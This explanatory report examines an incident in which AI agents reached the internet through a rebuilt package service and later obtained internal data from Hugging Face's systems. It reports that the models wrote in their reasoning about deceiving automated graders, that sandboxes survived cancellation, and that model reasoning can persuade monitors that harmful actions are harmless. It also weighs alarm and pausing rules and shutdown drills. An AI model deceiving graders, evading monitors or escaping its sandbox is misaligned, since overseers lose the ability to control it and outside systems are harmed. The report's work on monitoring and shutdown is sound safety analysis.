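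Requiring proof that an alarm is false is a sensible response to the June mistake, but it will interrupt some harmless work. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in a thousand, an evaluation with 30,000 runs will produce about 30 false alarms. Operators should accept these interruptions, because the alternative is to let staff under pressure explain alarms away. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments.

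Taking 30 minutes to notify people and another 30 to reach a decision can still be too slow. In the Mythos 5 incident, a malicious package was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Software should therefore immediately block any action that crosses the boundary and leave people to decide whether the run may resume.

The operator also has to check that stopping works, because cancelling a job does not necessarily end its sandboxes. In one of Yan and colleagues' stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the final clean-up, and at least 4,181 were surplus. In another test, a different sandbox manager left 191 sandboxes running after 215 cancelled requests. A shutdown drill should cut the network first, to limit the harm that any surviving process can do, then stop the agents and count what is still running. It should also cover shared services, where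 agents may have left files or scheduled work.

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This timing is plausible because the agents first reached the internet through the rebuilt package service just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems. A page two days after they reached the internet would still have met the estimate. OpenAI also found that the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders, which suggests that a monitor would have had clear evidence.

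But OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it has not published the monitor's false alarm rate. Anthropic's results show that a model's reasoning can also persuade a monitor that harmful actions are harmless. Future models may reveal less of their thinking, because Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded models based on their written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach models to hide their thinking.

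The estimate also covers only when the page would have arrived. The June alert gave OpenAI far more than a day's warning, and the intrusion still happened. A day would probably have been enough under the new pausing rule, if staff had followed it and the pause had reached every agent and shared service involved.
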